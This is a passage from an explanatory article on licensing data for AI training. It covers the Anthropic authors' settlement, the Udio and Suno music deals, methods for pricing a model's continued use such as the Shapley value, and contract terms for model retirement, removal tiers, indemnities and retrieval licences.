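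Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies of them. Scanned copies are exempt, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*.

Anthropic doesn't have to destroy any models. One objector asked for AI models to be deleted, but Martínez-Olguín ruled that this went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. Anthropic had also said it hadn't used any part of the two pirate datasets to train a commercially released language model. If that is right, deleting the models would not have undone the piracy.

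The owners of the listed books gave up their past claims about inputs, such as downloading and copying the books. They kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of unlisted books gave up no claims. The settlement therefore doesn't give Anthropic a licence, and Anthropic will still need permission or a defence such as fair use if it trains another model on the listed books.

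The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced that the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Faisal reported on 28 November that authors had started to receive them (*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). The first instalment is about $2,203.56 a book, roughly 70% of the total. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit of $450 million plus interest, according to TAA, an association of textbook authors (*Next steps in Bartz v Anthropic settlement resolving claim percentage differences*, 2026).

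Two law firms have appealed the judge's decision to exclude them from the attorney fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. A class member has also appealed, objecting to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have sued separately, according to Writer Beware.

### Why $3,000 is a poor price for a licensed book

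Anthropic settled *Bartz* to end a case about pirated copies. The settlement didn't put a price on training, which Judge Alsup had already held to be fair use, so the figure is weak evidence of what a licensor should be paid for continued use. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle, because statutory damages for the listed books could have ranged from about $362 million, at the minimum of $750 per work, to about $72 billion, at the maximum for wilful infringement.

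A developer whose licence has ended may owe damages for what it did later, but it didn't do what Anthropic paid for.

Anthropic paid about $3,000 each for books it had taken without permission, while the company that licensed HarperCollins's books paid $5,000 each for three years. The lower figure can be too little, because piracy would be cheaper than a licence if judges treated $3,000 as the most a book could be worth. But $3,000 may be far too much for a developer that keeps running its model for two months after a three-year licence ends, since two months of the $5,000 fee comes to about $278.

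The settlement also paid the same amount for every listed book, whether it was a bestseller or an obscure manual. A flat payment is a sensible way to settle half a million claims quickly, but it is little help in estimating what one archive contributes to a model.

### Replacing music models: Udio and Suno

Record companies have made deals with Udio and Suno, two AI music services they had sued. The deals include payment and new models trained on licensed music.

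Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. Udio agreed to launch a subscription service in 2026 with models trained on licensed recordings, and Universal's artists would receive money from both the settlement and the new licences, according to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Universal Music Group announced that Udio's existing product would stay available until then in a "walled garden", where users can make songs but can't take them elsewhere. Udio would also add filtering and fingerprinting, which identifies recordings by their sound.

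The new service had not launched as of May 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio's licensed AI music app will be called Starstruck*. Neither its launch nor the old model's retirement appears to have become public by early December. While the old weights stay in use, Universal's protection therefore depends on controlling what leaves the service.

Suno settled with Warner Music Group in November 2025. Warner announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and that "the current models will be deprecated" when it did. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* describes retiring the old models as a commitment in the settlement.

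Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said the company had trained them "entirely from scratch" on different data and would retire the previous models the same day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* describes the retirement as permanent. Suno announced the replacement within the promised year, but it could still keep the old weights.

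Suno trained the new models on music licensed by Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, and on users' preferences. It makes two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers. If Suno collected those preferences on songs from its old models, the old models may have slightly influenced the new ones, but much less than if it had trained the new ones on those songs.

Suno now gives its partners a share of its revenue. Warner and BMG have said that artists and songwriters will be paid, but MusicRadar reports that neither has disclosed how much individuals will receive.

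Universal and Sony didn't license their recordings for Suno's v6 and are still suing over the earlier models. Retiring a model stops further use, but it doesn't cancel claims about past training. Brody said v6 was better than its predecessors even without Universal's and Sony's recordings, and credited research and design more than data. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if he is right, those recordings may be worth less to Suno than their owners expect.

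### Pricing another year of use

Suppose the publisher in the opening case charged $3 million for a three-year licence. The developer also licensed a rival newspaper for $3 million and a set of repair manuals for $1.5 million. All three licences have ended. The developer wants to run its old model for one more year and then retire it.

Dividing the old fees by three gives $1 million for each newspaper and $500,000 for the manuals. This method is simple and uses prices the parties agreed to. But the old fee may have covered new articles and the right to train several models, while the developer now wants only to run one old model. On the other hand, the publisher may have set a low price because it expected the use to stop.

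A hypothetical royalty is the fee that a willing owner and a willing developer would have agreed on. Comparable deals can help estimate it. Tobitt reports that Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year, while Amazon pays the British publisher Reach based on use. Neither deal closely matches the case of an old model, and a usage-based fee would require a way to count each time the model uses an article.

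The date of the imaginary negotiation can matter more than the comparable deals. Before training, the developer could leave the archive out, so it would pay no more than the value it expected the archive to add. After training, refusing the publisher's price means retraining the model for $12.9 million. In patent cases, judges usually imagine the negotiation just before the infringement began. With an expired licence, that date falls after training, so the publisher could charge for the cost of removing the archive as well as for the archive's value. The developer has a good argument that this would reward the publisher for the timing of the dispute.

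A share of revenue rises and falls with the product's success. The developer in the earlier example earns $120 million a year, so a 5% share would give the three owners $6 million to divide. If the newspapers each supplied 45% of the licensed words and the manuals 10%, dividing the money by length would give each newspaper $2.7 million and the manuals' owner $600,000, regardless of how useful the words are.

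The parties could instead measure what each source contributed. Suppose the developer trains small models on different combinations, and estimates the extra yearly profit that each combination would bring compared with public data alone:

| Licensed sources used | Extra profit a year |
|---|---|
| Publisher's archive only | $6 million |
| Rival newspaper only | $6 million |
| Manuals only | $3 million |
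| Both newspapers | $7 million |
| Either newspaper and the manuals | $9 million |
| All three | $10 million |

The newspapers cover mostly the same events, so the second adds little to the first.

The leave-one-out method measures what the developer would lose if it lost one source and kept the others. Without the publisher's archive, the extra profit falls from $10 million to $9 million, so the archive is worth $1 million. The rival newspaper is also worth $1 million, and the manuals are worth $3 million. These figures add up to only $5 million because each newspaper can largely replace the other. If both newspapers left, the developer would lose $7 million.

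The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the sources could have arrived. For source i among n sources, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of the other sources, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of sources in it. The function v gives the extra profit from a group. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1.

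Three sources can be added in six orders. The publisher's archive adds $6 million in the three orders where it comes before the rival newspaper and $1 million in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average, $3.5 million. The rival's is also $3.5 million, and the manuals' is $3 million because they add that amount in every order. The three values sum to $10 million, the full value of the sources together.

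| Method | Publisher | Rival newspaper | Manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fee, pro rata | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| 5% of revenue, divided by length | $2.7 million | $2.7 million | $0.6 million |
| Leave-one-out | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Shapley value | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | $3.0 million |

The last two rows measure value and aren't necessarily fair prices. A developer that paid the owners the full $10 million would gain nothing from the licenses. But the parties could use the Shapley values to divide a smaller sum, such as the $6 million revenue share. Each newspaper would then get $2.1 million, and the manuals would get $1.8 million, three times their share when the money is divided by length.

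Leave-one-out seems more useful when one owner leaves and the rest are certain to stay, because it measures what the developer would lose. The Shapley value suits a payment that all the owners share, but it takes much more computation. It requires eight models for three sources, counting the one trained only on public data, and more than a million for 20 sources. Researchers can estimate it from a sample of the orders in which sources could be added, but the two sides could then dispute the estimate as well. Both methods also depend on how the developer measures profit and on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

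The old fee, adjusted for the narrower use, is probably the best starting point in most disputes. Measuring how much the data contributed to the model is worth the expense when the model depends heavily on one archive, or when neither side can find a comparable licence.

### A standard fallback licence

Negotiating separately makes sense for a large publisher, but the owner of a small website may lack both the staff and the bargaining power to do it. In 2026, Frank Fagan, a law professor, proposed a standard fallback licence for such cases. He was mainly concerned that useful sources would block future AI training because chatbots have taken their visitors.

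Fagan would offer the licence only if the material is valuable for training, its producer is likely to withdraw it unless paid, and voluntary licensing has failed because negotiation is too costly or one-sided. One of his examples is Gearspace, a forum where audio engineers have exchanged technical advice for years. He would exclude *The New York Times*, which has other income and can negotiate for itself.

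The licence would be non-exclusive, and producers could leave the scheme to make their own deals. Fagan would set the price near the cost of keeping a source open, including hosting and moderation, rather than try to calculate what each post contributes to a model. Producers will leave if the price is too low, and developers will avoid the scheme if it is too high. He also warns that guaranteed payments could encourage open websites to close so that they qualify. He thinks there should be no scheme if nobody can set a reliable price at reasonable cost.

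A common objection to standard licences is that they take away the owner's power to refuse. An author may object to AI training at any price, and the right to refuse also lets an owner ask for more money. Fagan accepts this objection to compulsory licensing and answers it with the right to leave the scheme. That answer works well for future training if small producers know about the scheme and can leave easily.

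The scheme works less well for a model already trained on a forum's posts. Unless it also required developers to retire or retrain their models, leaving would end the payments while developers could keep using models trained on the posts.

Fagan also suggests that courts could presume a licence for some material that owners have closed off, if the material has public value and poses little risk of replacing the owner's product, and if negotiations have failed. This would be hard to reconcile with a right to leave, since negotiations may have failed because the owner refused. A judge who denies an injunction and sets a royalty also imposes a licence in effect, but only after considering the harm to that particular owner.

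The publisher in the opening case probably wouldn't qualify for Fagan's licence, since it has already negotiated one deal and can negotiate another. The proposal seems more useful when a licensor turns out not to have owned the data it licensed. A developer that licensed a forum's posts might then owe money to thousands of contributors, and could not afford to negotiate with most of them individually.

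## Choosing a response and writing the next licence

A developer whose permission has ended usually has to combine several responses, because they meet different duties.

| Response | What it removes | How to verify it | Time it takes | Duty it can discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Stored files and retrieval copies | Searches for exact and altered copies, a certificate, an audit | Days or weeks, longer for backups | Return-or-destroy clause; erasure of stored personal data |
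| Filtering | Recognised passages in answers, but nothing in the weights | Prompting the model with the filter running | Days or weeks | Promise to limit outputs |
| Unlearning | Many memorised passages; other influence is uncertain | Extraction and membership tests, compared with small retrained models | Minutes to days, plus testing | Promise that the model won't reproduce the work; perhaps erasure from the weights |
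| Retraining | All the archive's influence, if no copy gets back in | Dataset manifest and training logs | Weeks of computing, then post-training and testing | Ban on using anything derived from the archive, once the old model is off |
| Scheduled retirement | Nothing until the date, when the model leaves service | Checking which models the developer still runs | Months or years | Agreed deadline for ending use |
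| Payment | Nothing | Signed agreement and payment record | Days, once the parties agree on a price | Compensation for past use; permission for future use, if the agreement grants it |

### One archive under three sets of facts

Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a publisher supplied 75 billion of them, or 0.5%, for $1 million a year. The developer expects to keep the model in service for two more years. Retraining would cost about $16 million, including the $12.9 million for computing calculated earlier, no matter how little data is removed.

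The other responses are much cheaper. Assume that finding and deleting the files costs $100,000 in staff time, and that a filter costs $200,000 over two years. Unlearning requires one training pass over the archive, which takes 0.5% of the original computation, or about $65,000. A pass over the same amount of retained text brings the total to about $129,000. Ten small comparison models, each with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, would add about $12,000. Failed attempts and staff time would add more.

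| Response | Rough cost | Licence expired, models survive | Licence terminated, silent on models | A tenth never licensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the files | $0.1 million | Meets the contract | Leaves the model in dispute | Leaves the model and past copying in dispute |
| Delete and filter | $0.3 million | Does more than the contract requires | Reduces copying in answers | Reduces copying in answers |
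| Delete, filter and unlearn | $0.44 million | Does more than the contract requires | Weakens a claim about memorised text | Weakens a claim about memorised text |
| Delete and pay the old fee for two years | $2.1 million | Buys a right the developer already has | Settles the dispute, if the publisher agrees | Does not bind the true owners |
| Delete and retrain | $16.1 million | Unnecessary | Ends future use, but not claims about past use | Ends future use, but not claims about past use |

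The expired licence lets the developer keep using models trained during the term but requires it to destroy the files. Doing nothing would cost the least, but it would breach the destruction clause. The developer can comply for $100,000, and it then has to leave the archive out of its next model or buy a new licence. The clause that lets the developer keep its models doesn't bind people named in the archive, so it may still have to answer their deletion requests.

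Suppose the publisher terminated the licence because the developer had stopped paying, and the contract doesn't mention trained models. The developer owes the arrears whatever else it does. Deleting the files would satisfy everything the contract expressly requires, but the publisher can still argue that the developer has no right to run the model. Adding a filter wouldn't address that argument, and unlearning would address it only if the publisher's claim were based solely on memorised text.

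The publisher might offer to allow the remaining two years of use for the old fee of $2 million. If the developer refuses, a court might order it to stop using the model, which would force it to retrain. Ignoring legal costs and damages, the offer is worth accepting if the chance of such an order is above 12.5% ($2 million ÷ $16 million). The real chance may be lower, because a lawsuit could outlast the model. Fastcase sued Alexi in November 2025, and no ruling on liability had become public a year later. But the publisher could ask for a preliminary injunction, and a long lawsuit could easily cost more than $2 million. A paid licence that ends when the model retires seems the best settlement here.

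The defective licence is the most dangerous of the three, although it concerns the least data. Suppose freelance writers own a tenth of the archive and never let the publisher license it. Their share is 7.5 billion tokens, or roughly six million articles of 1,000 words each, and the publisher charged $100,000 a year for that share. If the writers had registered 1% of the articles, or 60,000, in time to claim statutory damages, the usual minimum of $750 per work would come to $45 million. Paying the publisher doesn't protect the developer from the writers' claims, though it might owe nothing if its training was fair use.

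The developer should stop using the freelancers' articles at once, keep them locked away as evidence, and tell the publisher it is claiming under any indemnity. It can keep using the other nine-tenths under the licence. Testing the model on a sample of the freelancers' articles would show how much of their text it can reproduce, and so whether unlearning is worth trying. Even retraining, the most expensive response, wouldn't compensate the writers for copies the developer has already made.

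### The end of the term in published deals

Few companies publish their licences, but authors' groups have described parts of the three-year HarperCollins deal. HarperCollins didn't name the buyer, but Bloomberg identified it as Microsoft, citing an anonymous source, according to Publishers Weekly.

The Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024), which draws on news reports and a conversation with the head of HarperCollins Australia, gives the clearest account of what happens when the three-year licence ends. The buyer must renew it or stop using the books for training, fine-tuning or testing. That list doesn't include running a model already trained on them, so the buyer probably keeps its model, although the contract's exact wording could change that.

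The society asks why the buyer would renew if each new model builds on the last. A buyer that fine-tunes its old weights doesn't need to use the books again, so the author's $2,500 share may be the only payment she gets. A licensor that wants to be paid for each generation of models therefore has to charge for models built on old weights too.

The deal also limits the model's answers to 200 consecutive words, or 5% of a book's text in one session. The society asks what would stop someone from collecting a book in small pieces. At 5% a session, collecting the whole book would take 20 sessions. It is unclear from published accounts whether these limits continue after three years. The limits should continue, because a model that has memorised a book can still recite it in year four. A publisher should list output limits in the survival clause along with any right to keep the model.

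Other standard terms avoid expiry altogether. Created by Humans is a platform through which authors license books to AI companies. Under the terms described in the Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Created by Humans AI Licensing Platform*, a training licence may last for the full term of copyright, while licences for retrieval come up for renewal. Authors can leave the platform at any time, but their books stay in any licence already signed until it ends. An author who regrets a perpetual training licence can therefore keep her book out of new deals but can't withdraw it from that one. She has seven days to decline each proposed deal, and silence counts as consent. (The Guild receives 1% of the fees of authors it brings to the platform, and its chief executive sits on the platform's advisory board.)

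The United Kingdom has a collective licence for generative AI, through which one organisation licenses works from many publishers. The Copyright Licensing Agency originally planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025. Publishers began opting in only in March 2026, when the agency was still in early talks with AI companies (Tobitt, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, 2026). They choose which works to include and whether to allow training, fine-tuning or retrieval (Wiggin, *AI and Publishing*). An extended collective licence, by contrast, would include every owner in a sector unless they opted out (News/Media Alliance, *AI Licensing 101 Handout*, 2025).

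The Copyright Licensing Agency's *Generative AI Solution for Businesses* advertises an indemnity against third-party infringement claims, which could be valuable to a developer that can't check thousands of publishers' rights. It doesn't give a price or explain what happens to a trained model when the licence ends or a publisher leaves. Developers and publishers should get answers before they join, because a single model could contain the work of publishers that leave in different years.

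The terms of large private deals are mostly secret. Tom West, who runs the UK body that represents publishers in the collective scheme, told Tobitt that many deals are under non-disclosure agreements. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reports that Meta's partners have revealed little about how their deals work. News Corp's deal with Meta runs for three years, and an executive at the magazine company People Inc. described his company's deal as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Neither description shows whether Meta may keep using a model after the deal ends.

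### Keeping the model or setting a retirement date

Terms.Law recommends giving the developer a perpetual licence to train models and use them, but only temporary access to the dataset. This suits a developer that can't remove the archive cheaply and has customers who depend on the model. The publisher's main objection is that it has to set a price before anyone knows how successful the model will be. The term "models" may also turn out to cover every successor.

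One compromise is to name the model in the licence and charge extra for successors. Terms.Law describes a licence for one model, with a right to extend it for a further fee, as the usual answer for companies that license out their data. The clause should also let the developer compress the model or repair a security problem without asking permission, but it shouldn't let two more years of training count as a repair.

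Some AI companies accept the opposite rule for models they build for one customer. In a customer agreement quoted by ConductAtlas, a catalogue of AI companies' terms, Cohere promises that when the agreement ends "Cohere will destroy any Custom Models". Cohere can promise this because destroying one customer's model doesn't affect the others. A publisher could reasonably ask for the same term if a developer used its archive only to fine-tune a separate model. The term would be much harder to justify if the archive were 0.5% of a general model's training data.

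For a general model, a retirement date may be easier to agree on. An invented clause might read:

> Developer shall stop running every Covered Model within 18 months after this licence ends. A Covered Model is any model trained on the Archive, and any model built from that model's weights or trained on its outputs.

A retirement date gives the publisher a deadline it can enforce without proving what the weights contain, and gives the developer time to train a replacement and move its customers. But the publisher has to tolerate the old model for 18 months, and the developer has to meet the deadline even if its replacement is late. They can reduce both problems with a monthly fee that rises if the developer keeps using the old model past the deadline, which it may do for a few months at most. The clause also needs to state whether the developer may keep a stored copy. A retirement date is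 little use if the developer plans to release the weights.

### Removal in tiers

Sometimes one contributor withdraws while the main licence continues. Terms.Law's *Licensing archive imagery into a model training set* describes a contract designed for this, between an image archive and a developer. The archive licensed about a million images from their creators, and the developer agreed to pay a mid-six-figure sum. The archive assumed that the developer would retrain or adjust its model if a creator withdrew, while the developer assumed it had no duty to remove anything after signing. They discovered the disagreement before signing because their lawyers had to write the terms down.

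The final contract set out three levels of removal: de-identification, suppression of an image's influence, and full retraining. It allocated the cost according to the level used. When a removal request later arrived, de-identification was enough, and the parties then renewed the licence twice. The lawyer changed identifying details, including industries and amounts, so the case is better evidence of how to structure a contract than of how often these levels work.

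Tiers protect the developer because a request about one photograph doesn't automatically lead to a retraining bill larger than the whole licence fee. They also let the archive promise its creators some response. The drawback for creators is that the developer will prefer the cheapest level, and de-identification may remove only a name and leave the picture's influence on the model intact. The developer will worry about the retraining level, which could cost many times what it paid for the images.

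The contract should therefore tie each level to something the parties can measure. In the example with 15 trillion tokens, they might agree on these terms:

| Event | Response | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor withdraws | Delete the files, filter answers and leave the work out of the next model | Developer, up to a yearly limit |
| Tests still extract agreed passages | Unlearn and test again | Developer |
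| The archive withdraws works without a legal duty to do so | Retire the model early, if the archive wants that | Archive |
| The archive lacked the rights | The removal a court requires, up to retraining | Archive, under its indemnity |
| Developer trained outside the licence | Retire or retrain the model | Developer |

The parties could disagree about almost any row. An archive might refuse to pay for early retirement because its creators have strong moral objections, while a developer might refuse to unlearn a famous quotation that appears on many other websites. A test that compares the model with one not trained on the archive would resolve the dispute over the quotation.

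### Audits, warranties and indemnities

The image archive also won the right to audit the developer's training data logs periodically, under a confidentiality agreement. Logs can show whether withdrawn images went into the next model, but a publisher concerned about memorisation also needs the right to have someone test the weights. If the developer insists on an independent auditor, the parties must also agree on who pays.

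The developer needs information from the licensor too. Terms.Law suggests a provenance file, which records where each part of the data came from, when and how it was collected, and what consents apply. If the publisher in the example had prepared one, it might have noticed that freelancers owned a tenth of its archive. Licensors tend to resist because the full record could come out in a lawsuit. As a compromise, Terms.Law suggests that the licensor provide a summary at signing and the full record, in confidence, if somebody makes a claim.

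A warranty is the licensor's promise that certain facts are true. Terms.Law recommends that the licensor promise that it has the right to license the data, that training as agreed infringes nobody's rights, that it collected the data lawfully, and that nobody in the dataset has opted out. The last promise is hard to make because many licensors can't reliably check for opt-outs. Terms.Law would accept a promise limited to what the licensor knows, plus reasonable efforts to honour later opt-outs. Under that weaker promise, the developer bears the cost of any opt-out the licensor didn't know about.

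Book publishers may have trouble promising even that they hold the training rights. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing* argues that older publishing contracts never granted these rights, while some publishers claim them under clauses about other electronic uses. HarperCollins avoided this dispute by asking each author for separate consent. A developer should ask a publisher whether it relies on its existing contracts or on separate consent from authors, and ask to see the signed consents if it relies on those.

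An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses. It matters more than a warranty when a third party sues, because it can cover lawyers' fees and settlements as well as judgments. Developers argue that the licensor should bear this risk, since only the licensor can read its contracts with contributors. Publishers reply that the risk can be far larger than the fee. If the publisher in the example had limited its indemnity to one year's fees, the developer would recover $1 million of a possible $45 million. An unlimited indemnity would be worth little more if the publisher couldn't pay it, so the developer may do better with a smaller indemnity backed by insurance.

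Licensors usually ask for exceptions to the indemnity, including one for claims that would not have arisen if the developer hadn't mixed the archive with other data. Since a general model is always trained on a mixture, a loosely worded exception could cancel most of the indemnity. Terms.Law accepts the exception in principle but recommends drafting it narrowly. Under a fair version, the indemnity would still cover a claim that the publisher had no right to supply an article, because mixing that article with others didn't cause the problem.

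### Paying for retrieval

Licensors can avoid many of these arguments by licensing their archives for retrieval instead of training, because a retrieval system stops drawing on an archive when access ends. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so this comparison may exaggerate the change. Kelly doesn't think the market for training data is finished.

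In October 2026, large fixed deals seemed to be slowing, and AI companies were beginning to pay when content appears in answers (Pachal, 2026, *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*). Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective in November (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Payments depend on how an answer uses the content and whether it credits the publisher, according to an excerpt published in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Content used to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results displayed with credit to the Associated Press. Google has been expanding its own "pay-per-value" scheme (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*).

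The change is far from complete. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) describes Google seeking wider permissions from publishers, including permission to train. The New York Times' agreement with Amazon covers both displaying excerpts and training models (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Condé Nast's deal with Meta, revealed in November, also suggests that large agreements haven't stopped.

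Payment by use appeals to publishers because they keep earning from a popular product and can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. But their income becomes unpredictable, and they have to trust the developer's count of uses. Pachal argues that publishers should also be paid for the library behind the answers. A publisher could ask for a small fixed fee for access plus a payment for each use. The developer avoids paying for articles nobody needs, but its supplier can switch the service off, as Fastcase did to Alexi.

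Readers could also connect their own subscriptions to an AI model of their choice, a Financial Times executive told Digiday, and the same idea works for companies that have bought rights to use articles internally. The AI company then needs to check that each subscription is still active, because readers' access can end at different times.

A publisher can fully withdraw an article from retrieval only if the licence keeps retrieval separate from training. Suppose a chatbot retrieves an article, quotes it in an answer, and stores the conversation. If the developer later trains a model on stored conversations, the article enters the weights even though no one licensed it for training. The licence should therefore ban training on retrieved passages and on answers that reproduce them, and set a deadline for deleting cached copies and embeddings. Developers who want to learn from conversations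 to improve their products could still use customers' ratings of answers, as long as they remove the publisher's text first.
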